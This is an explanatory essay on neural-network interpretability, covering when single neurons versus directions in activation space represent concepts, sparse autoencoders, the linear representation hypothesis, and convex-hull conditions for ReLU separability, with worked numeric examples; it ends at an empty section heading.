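# When single neurons and when directions carry concepts in neural networks: a geometric account

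## Neurons, directions and activation space

An artificial neural network is a program made of layers, each of which computes one list of numbers from another. The first layer receives the input, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the last produces the output, such as the label "tiger". Nobody assigns a meaning to the lists in between. Training adjusts the network's weights, often billions of them, until the outputs come out right, and the lists in between end up holding whatever numbers serve that purpose. Interpretability research tries to find out what these numbers stand for. Much of it began with the hope that each number, or "neuron", would stand for one thing a person could name. Some neurons do, but the network can also distinguish a concept that no single neuron tracks. The difference between these cases is largely geometric.

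### Activation vectors

If a layer has three neurons and a photograph of a tiger makes them produce the numbers 2, 2 and 1, the layer's activation vector for that photograph is (2, 2, 1). This vector is also a point in a space with one axis per neuron, where each number gives the position along one axis. *Feature Visualization* (2017) calls the set of all such points "activation space". Real layers have hundreds or thousands of neurons, so nobody can draw their spaces, but the arithmetic is the same.

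A neuron is one coordinate of this space. A direction is more general: it is a unit vector, that is, a list of weights whose squares add up to 1, and an input's score on it is the weighted sum of the neuron activations. Neuron 1 is itself a direction, namely (1, 0, 0). The direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) slants between the first two axes. Here are invented values for three photographs:

| Photograph | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score on (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
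|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Zebra | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Goldfish | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 |

On each of the three neurons, the tiger falls between the other two animals, so no cutoff on a single neuron separates it from both. A cutoff of 2.6 along the slanted direction does. Almost any three points allow such a direction, but a real concept covers thousands of photographs, and a suitable direction may not exist for them.

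### A ReLU neuron has a flat boundary

The textbook neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's numbers, adds a constant called the bias, and replaces a negative result by zero. The last step goes by the name ReLU, for "rectified linear unit". Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, describe the neurons of InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, in just these terms. With weights w, inputs x and bias b:

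activation = max(0, w·x + b), where w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

The neuron is active where w·x + b is greater than zero. The points where this sum equals zero form a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in more. The weight vector is perpendicular to this boundary, so its direction determines the boundary's tilt. The bias determines the boundary's position, at a distance of −b divided by the length of w from the origin, measured along w. The neuron's activation region, the set of inputs on which it is active, is therefore a half-space containing everything on one side of the boundary but not the boundary itself. The exception is a neuron whose weights are all zero, which is either always active or never active.

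Suppose the next layer has a neuron with weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and bias −2.6. The tiger gives 2.8 − 2.6 = 0.2, so the neuron is active. The zebra gives −0.8 and the goldfish −0.2, and ReLU turns both into zero. If the bias rises to −2, the boundary moves towards the origin and the neuron also becomes active for the goldfish, with an activation of 0.4. If the bias stays at −2.6 and the weights change to (1, 0, 0), the neuron is active only for the zebra. Doubling both the weights and the bias doubles the activation without moving the boundary.

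The example also shows that whether a direction corresponds to a single neuron depends on the layer. The slanted direction in the three-neuron layer is an axis of the next layer. The half-space lies in the space of the previous layer's activations, not in the space of photographs. Because several layers of sums and ReLUs separate the pixels from a late neuron, the set of pixel patterns that activate it can have a very irregular boundary.

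Image networks apply the same weights at every position in the picture, so each neuron exists in many copies. Together, the copies form a "channel", and people who write about vision models often say "neuron" when they mean a channel.

### Three places to look in a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer the word "neuron" has caused real confusion. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token, the residual stream, which every layer updates by addition. A layer has two parts. Its attention block moves information between tokens. Its MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each token separately. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, with a for the attention output and m for the MLP output, the update is

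new residual stream = old residual stream + a + m.

Inside the MLP block, a matrix maps the token's vector to a vector that is usually several times longer, and a nonlinear function acts on each entry. The results are the MLP activations. A second matrix, the down projection, then combines them into the shorter MLP output, which has as many entries as the residual stream.

Researchers have treated the entries of each of these three lists as neurons. Only the MLP activations come directly from a function that acts on each coordinate separately. This gives their axes a special standing (a "privileged basis") that the axes of the other two lists lack or have to acquire in some other way. The choice of list has large practical effects. Arora and colleagues looked in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, for a small set of components that would account for the model's choice between verb forms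 such as "is" and "are". The sets were about a hundred times smaller when they used MLP activations than when they used MLP outputs. Earlier work had used the outputs as its "neurons" when comparing them with other kinds of component, which made neurons look worse than they are.

The half-space picture is exact for ReLU neurons but not for all others. Llama 3 models use SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies a sum z by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, so a negative sum gives a slightly negative activation instead of zero. Their MLPs are also gated, meaning that each activation is the product of a SiLU output and a second weighted sum. This product is positive when the two sums have the same sign, so the region of positive activation is a pair of opposite wedges between two flat boundaries. A theorem about half-spaces does not apply to such a neuron without modification.

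### One concept or several

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. The standard polysemantic example is neuron 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* (2017) generated images that activate this neuron, and they showed cats, foxes and cars. The method starts from random noise and changes the image step by step to raise the neuron's activation, with an added term that pushes several such images to differ from one another.

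Three years later Olah and colleagues listed cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars as its triggers. They rejected the possibility that it responds to some subtle feature common to all three, because the generated images contained cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but no such feature. They also distinguished polysemantic neurons from neurons that respond to several views of one thing, such as a dog head facing either way. By contrast, *Curve Detectors*, a later article in the same series, found strong evidence that neurons responding to curved lines at a particular angle do not respond about equally to different kinds of stimulus. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

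In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew the earlier interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron and said it detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes reduce its activation. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it is active for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. The response to pool tables is good evidence for the new interpretation, since the old one gave no reason to expect it. But one would not expect a contour detector alone to respond to fur and whiskers, and Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objects that Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is too loose.

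Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the list of concepts used to describe it, so part of the disagreement disappears once that list is explicit. A neuron that responds to cats and cars is polysemantic if the list contains "cat" and "car", but may be monosemantic if it contains "pointed contour". Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use this example in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* and conclude that the two readings do not conflict. Calling a neuron polysemantic also doesn't identify the cause. One possible cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. But as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out, neurons can also mix concepts whose directions are orthogonal to each other but not aligned with the neuron axes.

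### Sparse autoencoders

If the axes mix concepts, one can search for better directions. The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the first. It has to rebuild each vector out of a large stock of directions while using only a few of them at a time. Let x be an activation vector with n entries, and let m be the number of features in the SAE, its width. The SAE computes

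scores: z = E(x − p) + b

activations: a = ReLU(z) or a = TopK(z)

rebuilt vector: x̂ = Da + q

Here E and D are matrices and p, b and q are constant vectors, all learned in training. Each feature has two directions, which need not point the same way. Row i of E is the encoder direction of feature i, and together with p and b it determines on which inputs the feature has a positive score. Column i of D is the decoder direction, which the feature adds to the rebuilt vector in proportion to its activation.

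In the ReLU version every feature is an ordinary ReLU neuron with a half-space as its activation region. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ),

the squared error of the rebuilt vector plus a penalty on total activation. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and, as a rule, a worse reconstruction. The Top-K version drops the penalty and minimises the error alone. It keeps the k largest scores, applies ReLU to them and sets all the others to zero. A feature's activity then depends on its rivals. With k = 2 and scores of 3, 2 and 1, the third feature is off; with scores of 0.5, −1 and 1 it is on, though its own score is 1 both times. The activation region of a Top-K feature therefore lies inside a half-space but can have a complicated shape, even several separate pieces.

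Width and L0 describe an SAE's size. Width is the number of features available, often given as a multiple of n. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on a single layer of 512 neurons, so the widest had 256 times as many features as the layer had neurons. L0 is the mean number of features active per input. In a Top-K SAE, it cannot exceed k. In a ReLU SAE, it depends on λ and the data, so researchers measure it after training rather than setting it directly.

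### Measuring a match

To decide whether a neuron or an SAE feature matches a concept, one needs a way to compare two sets: the inputs that show the concept and the inputs in the activation region. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 photographs show tigers, and that a feature is active on 60 photographs, 40 of them tigers. Precision is the share of the active cases that are right, 40/60 or 0.67. Recall is the share of the tigers that the feature catches, 40/50 or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

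F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73.

F1 reaches 1 only when the feature is active on every tiger photograph and no others. Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a feature that is never active is correct on the 950 photographs without tigers and so scores 95 per cent. Its F1 is zero because it detects no tigers. A feature that is always active has perfect recall but an F1 of about 0.10.

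F1 depends on how common the concept is in the test set. If the test set had ten times as many photographs without tigers, and the feature made mistakes on them at the same rate, its false alarms would grow from 20 to 200. F1 would fall from 0.73 to 0.28, although the feature itself is unchanged. This makes scores from different test sets hard to compare.

### One cell per concept, or a pattern over many

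Neuroscientists were already arguing in the 1960s and 1970s over whether the brain might devote a cell to each familiar thing. Their stock example, half a joke, was the "grandmother cell", active only at the sight of one's grandmother. Such a local code is easy to read, and two things seen at once do not interfere. In a distributed code, a pattern over many cells stands for each thing. The main argument for it is capacity: ten on-off cells can represent ten things if each cell stands for one, but they can form 1,024 patterns. A distributed code also survives the loss of a cell, but the patterns for two things present together can interfere. Researchers on artificial networks took up the distributed view in the 1980s, and Arora and colleagues still cite Paul Smolensky's work of 1986 for the idea that concepts need not line up with neurons. The local view got some support in 2005, when a team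 recording from human patients found a cell that responded to pictures of the actress Halle Berry, including pictures of her in costume, and even to her printed name. But a recording session can only test a limited set of pictures, so it cannot show that such a cell responds to nothing else.

In terms of activation space, the dispute involves two questions. The first is whether some direction, with some cutoff, separates the inputs that show a concept from those that do not. The second is whether that direction is one of the layer's own axes. For the invented tiger, such a direction existed but was not an axis. Rotating all of a layer's activation vectors together about the origin shows why the two questions can have different answers. The rotation preserves every distance and angle, so if some direction separated a set of inputs before, some direction still does afterwards. But the axes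 stay fixed, so the neurons take different values. A rotation that carries (0.6, 0.8, 0) onto the first axis would give the tiger 2.8 on neuron 1, the zebra 1.8 and the goldfish 2.4. The layer would then have a neuron that separates the tiger from the other two animals, although it would distinguish the three no better than before.

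## A concept as a set of examples and as a direction

Researchers define a concept such as "tiger" either as the set of inputs it applies to or as a direction in activation space. Whether some direction separates tigers from everything else depends on which definition they use. The two definitions conflict even in simple cases, and most experiments require elements of both.

### The inputs a concept applies to

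Philosophers call the set of things a concept applies to the concept's extension. A class nominalist identifies the concept with this set, while a Platonist holds that the concept is an abstract entity independent of its instances. Zhang and colleagues choose the class-nominalist definition for a practical reason. Researchers usually interpret a neuron or an SAE feature by looking for a pattern in the inputs that activate it most strongly, so their evidence is a set of examples whatever they believe about concepts.

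Under this definition, a human concept and an activation region are both sets of inputs, so one can compare them by counting the concept's inputs that fall outside the region and the other inputs that fall inside it. Like accuracy, this count is misleading when the concept is rare, and Zhang and colleagues use F1 in their experiments.

One of these experiments concerned the first letters of tokens in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. First letters make good test concepts because it is clear which tokens begin with a given letter. For each letter and each of 36 SAEs, the team took the feature with the smallest activation region among those active on 70 per cent of the letter's tokens. The region roughly matched the set of tokens beginning with the letter in only 5 per cent of cases. The regions tended to include tokens with the letter in second position, and the region for b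 also contained "getBean" and "listBox". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs had learned something closer to "the letter near the start", which a check limited to words beginning with the letter would not have revealed.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The other definition grew out of work on word vectors, the lists of numbers that language models use for words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that the difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" points roughly the same way as the difference between "queen" and "king". The general claim that high-level concepts correspond to directions goes by the name "linear representation hypothesis". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that people used it for at least three different claims:

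- Subspace: the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen, lie along a common line.
- Measurement: a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the concept, can read off how probable the concept is.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the activations changes the concept and leaves other concepts alone.

They themselves define a concept as a factor of variation that one can change in isolation. Gender is an example, since "king" and "queen" differ only in gender. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and the choice between English and French are causally separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. The English–French and English–Russian contrasts are not, since a word cannot change from English to both French and Russian at once.

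The link between the subspace and measurement claims takes one line of algebra. Let λ be the vector that the model computes from the text so far, and γ(y) the vector for a possible next word y. The model makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ·γ(y)), so

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

If the differences for all such pairs point along one vector, then a weighted sum with that vector's entries as weights gives the log-odds of the female word for every pair, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. The direction comes only from matched words, so it is not affected by accidental correlations that a probe could learn. For example, if the French texts in a probe's training data were mostly about men, a probe for French could also learn to respond to signs of maleness.

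Park and colleagues tested 27 contrasts in Meta's language model LLaMA-2, including verb forms, translations and pairs of common and rare synonyms. For each word pair, they averaged the differences of all the other pairs of the same kind and checked whether the held-out pair's difference pointed the same way as that average. For 26 of the contrasts, the pairs lined up much better than random word pairs did. The exception was the contrast between a thing and its part, for which they found no common direction. A French–Spanish direction built from word pairs also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. This is good evidence for the measurement claim because the passages were not used to build the direction.

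These results concern the model's last layer, where the text vector is compared with the vocabulary, and the paper leaves the intermediate layers to future work. They also concern contrasts, but a concept like "animal" has no natural opposite. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), Park and colleagues extend the theory to such concepts by giving each a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A set of categories then forms a polytope, the many-dimensional relative of a polygon. They estimated vectors for more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database of word meanings. But *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of both papers, reports that the same orthogonality and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. Two random directions in a space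 with thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so orthogonality alone is weak evidence that a direction means something.

A model's predictions do not determine the angles between differences of word vectors. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix and every text vector by the inverse of its transpose can change these angles, but it leaves all the products λ·γ(y), and therefore all the predictions, the same. Park and colleagues therefore choose a way of measuring angles that makes causally separable concepts orthogonal, and they estimate it from how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) extends this point by describing the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

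### A direction without a cutoff

On the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), lowering the cutoff from 2.6 to 2 added the goldfish to the set containing the invented tiger. The same direction therefore produced two sets, which are two concepts under the extensional definition. Ordinary language has many such cases. For example, "warm" and "hot" both refer to high temperatures and differ only in their cutoffs.

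Different directions can also select the same set of examples. On the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0), the tiger scores 2.8, the zebra 2.4 and the goldfish 1.8, so a cutoff of 2.6 again selects only the tiger. With a finite set of examples and some gap between the tiger and the rest, a whole range of directions will select it. We therefore can't infer from the set which of these directions the network uses, if it uses any.

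Zhang and colleagues therefore object that a direction alone does not specify a concept. A ReLU neuron does specify a set, because it has a bias as well as a weight vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two definitions similarly, by putting thresholds on attribute directions and ordering the resulting sets from narrow to broad.

For Park and colleagues, a direction such as "male–female" is a dimension along which outputs vary, not a set of examples, so it needs no cutoff. The objection applies when a researcher finds a direction and then labels it "tiger", as if the direction determined which photographs count as tigers.

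### Reading a concept and writing it

Measurement and intervention can require different directions. Suppose a layer with two neurons holds two quantities, the amount of striping in a picture, c, and the amount of sunlight, s, in the form

x = c(1, 0) + s(1, 1) = (c + s, s).

A picture with c = 2 and s = 1 has the activation vector (3, 1). To read c, we need weights (w₁, w₂) that cancel the sunlight term. The weighted sum is w₁c + (w₁ + w₂)s, so w₁ must be 1 and w₂ must be −1. The reading direction is (1, −1), up to length, and it gives 3 − 1 = 2, which equals c. Reading along (1, 0) would give 3, the same score as for a picture with no stripes and s = 3.

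To write c, one adds (1, 0), which increases striping by one unit without changing the sunlight. The result is (4, 1), which means c = 3 and s = 1. Adding the reading vector (1, −1) instead gives (4, 0), which means c = 4 and s = 0, so striping increases by two units and the sunlight disappears. Someone who fits a good probe and then steers the network along the probe's weights can make this mistake.

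When there are as many quantities as neurons, the reading vectors are the rows of the inverse of the matrix whose columns are the writing vectors. The reading and writing directions coincide for every concept only when the writing vectors are all orthogonal to one another. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes the same distinction under the names "linear representation" and "linear accessibility". In its example, the writing vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but a probe can still recover each feature perfectly if the probe is orthogonal to the other feature's writing vector. Park and colleagues prove a matching condition for language models, in which the vector that writes gender has a positive product with the vector that reads gender and a product of zero with the vector that reads any causally separable concept.

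Whether a concept's direction is one of the layer's own axes can therefore depend on whether we are reading the concept or writing it. In the example, we can read sunlight perfectly from neuron 2 alone, but writing it changes both neurons. Reading striping takes both neurons, although we can write it by changing only neuron 1.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) shows that a fitted classifier's weights can point in a different direction from the concept. In its simulated two-neuron data, the concept adds (1, 0) and an unrelated distractor adds variation in another direction. As the experimenters rotated the distractor, the classifier's weights turned away from (1, 0) to keep the distractor's variation out of the score. A change of units can also separate the two directions, since multiplying the first coordinate by 1,000 shrinks the classifier's weight on it in proportion. The classifier was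 fitted to tell the examples apart, so neither result is a fault in it.

### Finding both directions without labels

In a real network, nobody knows the writing vectors in advance. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, try to recover both directions for each concept in image networks. They call the writing direction "encoding" and the reading direction "decoding". They model the activation vector of an image patch as a sum of concept vectors, each scaled by its concept's strength, plus distractors and a constant.

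Given a reading score z for a concept, an older formula estimates the writing direction as

cov(x, z) / var(z),

which measures how each neuron's activation changes, on average, as the score rises. If striping and sunlight are independent, the formula returns (1, 0), the right answer. But suppose striped pictures tend to be darker, so that s falls by half a unit on average for each unit of c. The formula then returns (1, 0) − 0.5(1, 1) = (0.5, −0.5), which would disturb the sunlight.

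Such correlations are normal, because a patch that shows a car generally does not show a tree. Doumanoglou and colleagues therefore compute the formula only on patches where the concept is present. They assume that among patches that all show cars, the strength of "car" no longer carries information about the strength of "tree". This assumption is reasonable for concepts that exclude each other, but less reasonable for fur and whiskers, which may well grow stronger together in the patches that contain them.

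The method learns the reading and writing directions together. It sorts unlabelled patches into clusters with flat boundaries, so that each patch belongs to only a few, and the vector perpendicular to each boundary becomes a reading direction. A penalty pushes each reading direction to be orthogonal to the writing directions of the other concepts. A further step, "Uncertainty Region Alignment", uses the network's weights. It moves each patch to a point where the outputs of all the concept detectors are uncertain, and favours directions for which the network's class prediction is also maximally uncertain there. The class prediction should be uncertain when the evidence about concepts is ambiguous, so this step favours concepts that influence the output over patterns that are only present in the activations.

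The team tested recovery on synthetic data with known answers. The data had three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions, and each image had two patches with one concept each. The learned detectors matched the true concepts exactly, with an overlap of 1.0 (shared patches divided by all patches in either set). The estimated strengths had a root-mean-square error of 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 5, and the writing directions aligned perfectly with the true ones. Removing the orthogonality penalty made the writing directions worse. In a separate check with the true strengths supplied, the older formula was less reliable when it used all patches than when it used only those with the concept.

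The simulation made the task easier for the method because it generated patches with the same linear model that the method assumes. It also left a gap in concept strength between absent cases, which reached at most 2.25, and present cases, which started at 2.75, so no concept had borderline cases. The evidence from real vision networks is more indirect because the true directions are unknown. There, the learned directions often scored substantially better on interpretability measures than those from principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation, two standard ways of factoring a matrix of activations.

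With both the reading and writing directions, one can also calculate how much a concept in an image patch contributed to the network's decision. Doumanoglou and colleagues multiply the writing direction's effect on the class score by the amount of the concept that the reading direction detects in the patch, relative to a baseline. The reading direction alone can locate a boat in a picture but can't show whether boats affect the classifier's decision.

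### Shared examples, samples and blurred edges

The extensional definition also has a problem, because it cannot distinguish concepts that apply to exactly the same examples. Philosophers' stock example is "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys", which supposedly apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. Such pairs are common in datasets. If every tiger in a collection of photographs stands in tall grass and no other animal does, "tiger" and "animal in tall grass" are the same set of photographs, so comparing sets on that collection cannot show which of the two a neuron detects.

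Directions can distinguish such concepts, but the data may not show which direction belongs to which concept. Suppose that striping and sunlight are equal in every picture, so that x = c(2, 1). The weights (1, −1), which read striping, and (0, 1), which read sunlight, give identical scores on the entire dataset. On a new picture with c = 2 and s = 0, whose vector is (2, 0), the scores are 2 and 0 respectively. A probe fitted to the original pictures could have learned either set of weights. Under both definitions, the remedy is to find or make a picture in which one quantity changes and the other does not. Park and colleagues use matched pairs for this purpose.

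The extension could instead include all possible inputs, not just the collected ones. Zhang and colleagues partly do this by distinguishing "separation", a match on the data, from "approximation", a match over the whole activation space, where a region also counts as wrong if it includes large empty areas around the concept. But one has to decide how much weight to give each part of the space, and many points in it may correspond to no photograph, which makes it hard to say whether they belong to the concept "tiger".

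Even with ordinary inputs, the choice of sample matters a lot. Zhang and colleagues fitted a rule to describe the activation region for the letter b in Gemma-2-2B. The rule scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

Graded concepts are also awkward to define by examples. To study sentiment, Zhang and colleagues split Yelp reviews into sentences, gave each sentence the star rating of its review and treated the five ratings as five concepts. A neutral sentence such as "We went on a Tuesday" therefore counts as an example of one-star sentiment if it comes from a one-star review. Nothing about language determines where three stars end and four begin, either. A linear classifier had the lowest error when separating one star from the other ratings and the highest when separating four stars. That would make sense if sentiment runs roughly along a line, because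 a single cutoff can separate one end of a line but not a band near the middle. A score along a direction suits graded concepts better because it preserves degrees and doesn't require a cutoff until someone needs one.

The choice of definition depends on the task. Suppose someone suspects that a classifier recognises tigers by the grass around them. To test whether a particular neuron detects grass, and how often it is wrong, they need a set of photographs with grass and a set without. To measure how much grass the layer registers in one photograph, they can use the reading direction. To test whether the classifier relies on grass, they have to reduce the layer's activation along the writing direction and see whether the score for "tiger" falls.

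### Concepts without a human name

Both definitions allow for concepts that no human language has a word for. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such concepts are common. In their view, some concepts belong only to humans, some belong only to machines, and even those that seem shared differ on close inspection. One of their examples is a neuron that OpenAI researchers found in 2017, whose activation tracked the sentiment of a text fairly well. Calling it the "sentiment neuron" invites people to assume that it always follows the human concept of sentiment. Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new word and leave open how closely it matches the human concept.

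Hewitt and colleagues' best case for concepts that only machines have comes from games. A team led by Lisa Schut extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero, a chess program stronger than any human, and taught them to four grandmasters who had each won a world championship title. The grandmasters could learn the patterns but had not found them on their own. AlphaGo's surprising 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 is better known but is weaker evidence. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a general concept may lie behind the move, but nobody has identified one yet.

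They also propose making new words by adding an invented word to a language model's vocabulary and training only that word's vector on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The pairs serve as the set of examples, and the trained vector steers the model whenever a user includes the word in a prompt. In one test, a Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the new word, it nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had about a 20 per cent chance of including a number chosen at random. A new word for "diverse" made the guesses much more varied.

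That word conveyed a human concept to the model. To convey a concept the other way, the team trained a word for answers that Gemma itself rates as good. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the team used the word to ask for extremely good answers, and 3.2 when they asked for extremely bad ones. The gap is modest, and "what Gemma rates highly" is already an adequate English description, so the experiment is better evidence for the technique than for a concept that has no name. Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description can often replace a new word, but object that long descriptions are clumsy to use and hard to combine.

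Zhang and colleagues suggest that activation regions without a human label are natural candidates for such words. They include Cammarata's reading of the cat-and-car neuron as a single concept that the usual vocabulary does not name. But the extensional definition counts any set of examples as a concept, so a collection of 1,000 photographs contains 2¹⁰⁰⁰ concepts, nearly all of them uninteresting. Considering only regions that a network has learned helps, but not enough. When Zhang and colleagues looked at inputs that activate two SAE features at once, some of the overlaps made sense as new concepts and others meant nothing, despite 18-fold co-activation. Hewitt and colleagues use a stricter test, counting a new word as a success only if people can use it to communicate something useful, for instance to get the answers they wanted from the model.

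## When one neuron, or several together, can separate a concept

The activation region of a ReLU neuron is always a half-space, but the activation vectors that show a concept can form almost any shape. Zhang and colleagues worked out which of these shapes one neuron can match and which several neurons can match together. Their theorems allow any choice of weights and biases, so they limit what every ReLU layer and ReLU SAE can do but don't predict what training will produce.

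### Three standards for a match

To combine neurons, we choose a set of them, call it a unit, and count the unit as active only when all its members are active. Its activation region is the overlap of its members' half-spaces, and a single neuron is a unit with one member. Let C be the set of points that show the concept, D the rest of the data, and θ the unit's activation region. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three standards, each stricter than the one before:

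- Detection: θ covers C, and may cover other points too.
- Separation: θ covers C and contains no point of D.
- Approximation: θ coincides with C throughout activation space, including the parts where there are no data.

Detection alone is a weak standard, because a neuron with a large enough bias is active on all the data and so detects every concept. Separation is the relevant standard for sorting a given collection of inputs, and it allows concepts to overlap. For example, a photograph of a red car belongs to C when the concept is "car", so a car neuron should be active on it even though the photograph also shows "red".

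Real matches are rarely perfect. Zhang and colleagues call the share of the data on which θ and C disagree the separation error. Its relation to F1 is

F1 = 1 − separation error / (share of the data in C + share of the data in θ).

The separation error is 1 minus the accuracy, so for a rare concept, a neuron that is never active can have a smaller error than a useful one.

The approximation error measures the same disagreement under a weighting that can also count empty parts of the space.

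### What one neuron can separate

Suppose activation vectors have two entries, x and y, and five concepts fill five discs of radius 0.5. One disc is centred at the origin and the others at (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). A neuron with the score x − 1 separates the right-hand disc, where x is at least 1.5, from the other four, where x is at most 0.5. Similar neurons separate each of the other three outer discs from the rest.

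No single neuron is active only in the central disc. A neuron's score is a weighted sum plus a constant, so its score at the origin is the average of its scores at (2, 0) and (−2, 0). If the score at the origin is positive, at least one of the other two must be positive as well. The same holds for (0, 2) and (0, −2), so any neuron that is active at the origin is also active in at least two of the outer discs.

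The general rule uses convex hulls. The convex hull of a set, Conv(C), contains all weighted averages of its points, with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. In the plane, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the set. Zhang and colleagues assume that the data are bounded and that C includes its own boundary, and prove that one ReLU neuron can separate C from D exactly when

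Conv(C) and the closure of Conv(D) have no point in common.

The closure of a set is the set together with its boundary. In the example, the hull of the four outer discs contains the central disc, so the condition fails for the central disc.

One half of the proof repeats the averaging argument. If every point of C has a positive score, so does every weighted average of those points. If no point of D has a positive score, neither does any weighted average of them or any limit of such averages. The two hulls therefore cannot share a point, because its score would be both positive and not positive.

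For the other half, suppose the two hulls have no common point. Because both are closed and bounded, there is a closest pair of points, u in the concept's hull and v in the other. Take the weights w = u − v and put the boundary halfway between u and v, which means a bias of

b = −(‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/2.

The score is then ‖u − v‖²/2 at u and −‖u − v‖²/2 at v. No point of the concept's hull scores lower than u. If one did, moving slightly from u towards it would reach a point in the hull closer to v, but u and v are the closest pair. The same argument shows that no point of the other hull scores higher than v. For the right-hand disc, u is (1.5, 0) and v is (0.5, 0), and the recipe produces the neuron x − 1 again.

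The closure matters when a concept touches its neighbours. Suppose the data fill the line from 0 to 2 and the concept is the part from 0 to 1, including 1. No neuron can separate this concept exactly, because any neuron active at 1 is also active at some points just above 1. But a neuron active exactly on the points below 1 misses only the point 1, so its measured error is zero if no single point carries any weight.

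### What several neurons can separate together

Two neurons with scores 1 − x − y and 1 + x + y are enough to separate the central disc. Both scores depend only on x + y, which, within each disc, differs from its value at the centre by at most 0.71.

| Disc | Range of x + y | Neuron 1 − x − y | Neuron 1 + x + y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | −0.71 to 0.71 | active | active |
| Right and top | 1.29 to 2.71 | inactive | active |
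| Left and bottom | −2.71 to −1.29 | active | inactive |

Only the central disc activates both neurons. Each neuron is active on three of the five discs, so it counts as polysemantic. If the discs hold equal numbers of points, each neuron has an F1 of 0.5 for the central disc, while the two together have an F1 of 1. So a polysemantic neuron can supply one of the boundaries needed to describe a concept precisely.

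The next layer can turn this unit into one neuron. After ReLU, the two activations add up to exactly 2 on the central disc and to at least 2.29 on the other discs. A next-layer neuron that subtracts both activations from 2.1 is therefore active only on the central disc.

Zhang and colleagues prove that some finite unit can separate C from D exactly when

Conv(C) and the closure of D have no point in common.

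This condition is weaker than the one for a single neuron because it involves only the concept's hull. The other points may surround the concept as long as none lies inside its hull or on the hull's edge. This is enough when the dataset is finite. For each point of D, the closest-point construction above gives a neuron that is active on all of C and inactive at that point. Together, these neurons form a unit that separates C and has at most as many members as D has points. If D is infinite, each neuron also excludes a small neighbourhood of its point, and finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the closure of D because it is closed and bounded. Conversely, the averaging argument applies to each member of a unit, so a unit that is active on all of C is active on the whole hull of C and cannot exclude a point of D that lies there.

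No such unit can separate a ring from a disc inside it. Let C be all points at a distance between 1.5 and 2 from the origin, and let another concept fill the disc of radius 0.5 around the origin. Each point of the disc lies on a straight line between two points of the ring, so every neuron that is active on the whole ring is also active on the whole disc. Adding more neurons to the unit doesn't help, because the same is true of each one. If the ring and the disc hold equally many points, a unit that is active on the whole ring has an F1 of at most 0.67 for C.

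Three neurons can do the reverse task, separating the disc from the ring, if their boundaries form an equilateral triangle with each side 0.6 from the origin. The disc fits inside the triangle, whose corners are 1.2 from the origin and so don't reach the ring. The difficulty with the ring arises only in this plane. If an earlier layer supplied a third coordinate equal to x² + y², one neuron could separate the ring from the disc, because that coordinate would be at least 2.25 on the ring and at most 0.25 on the disc.

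### How many neurons it takes

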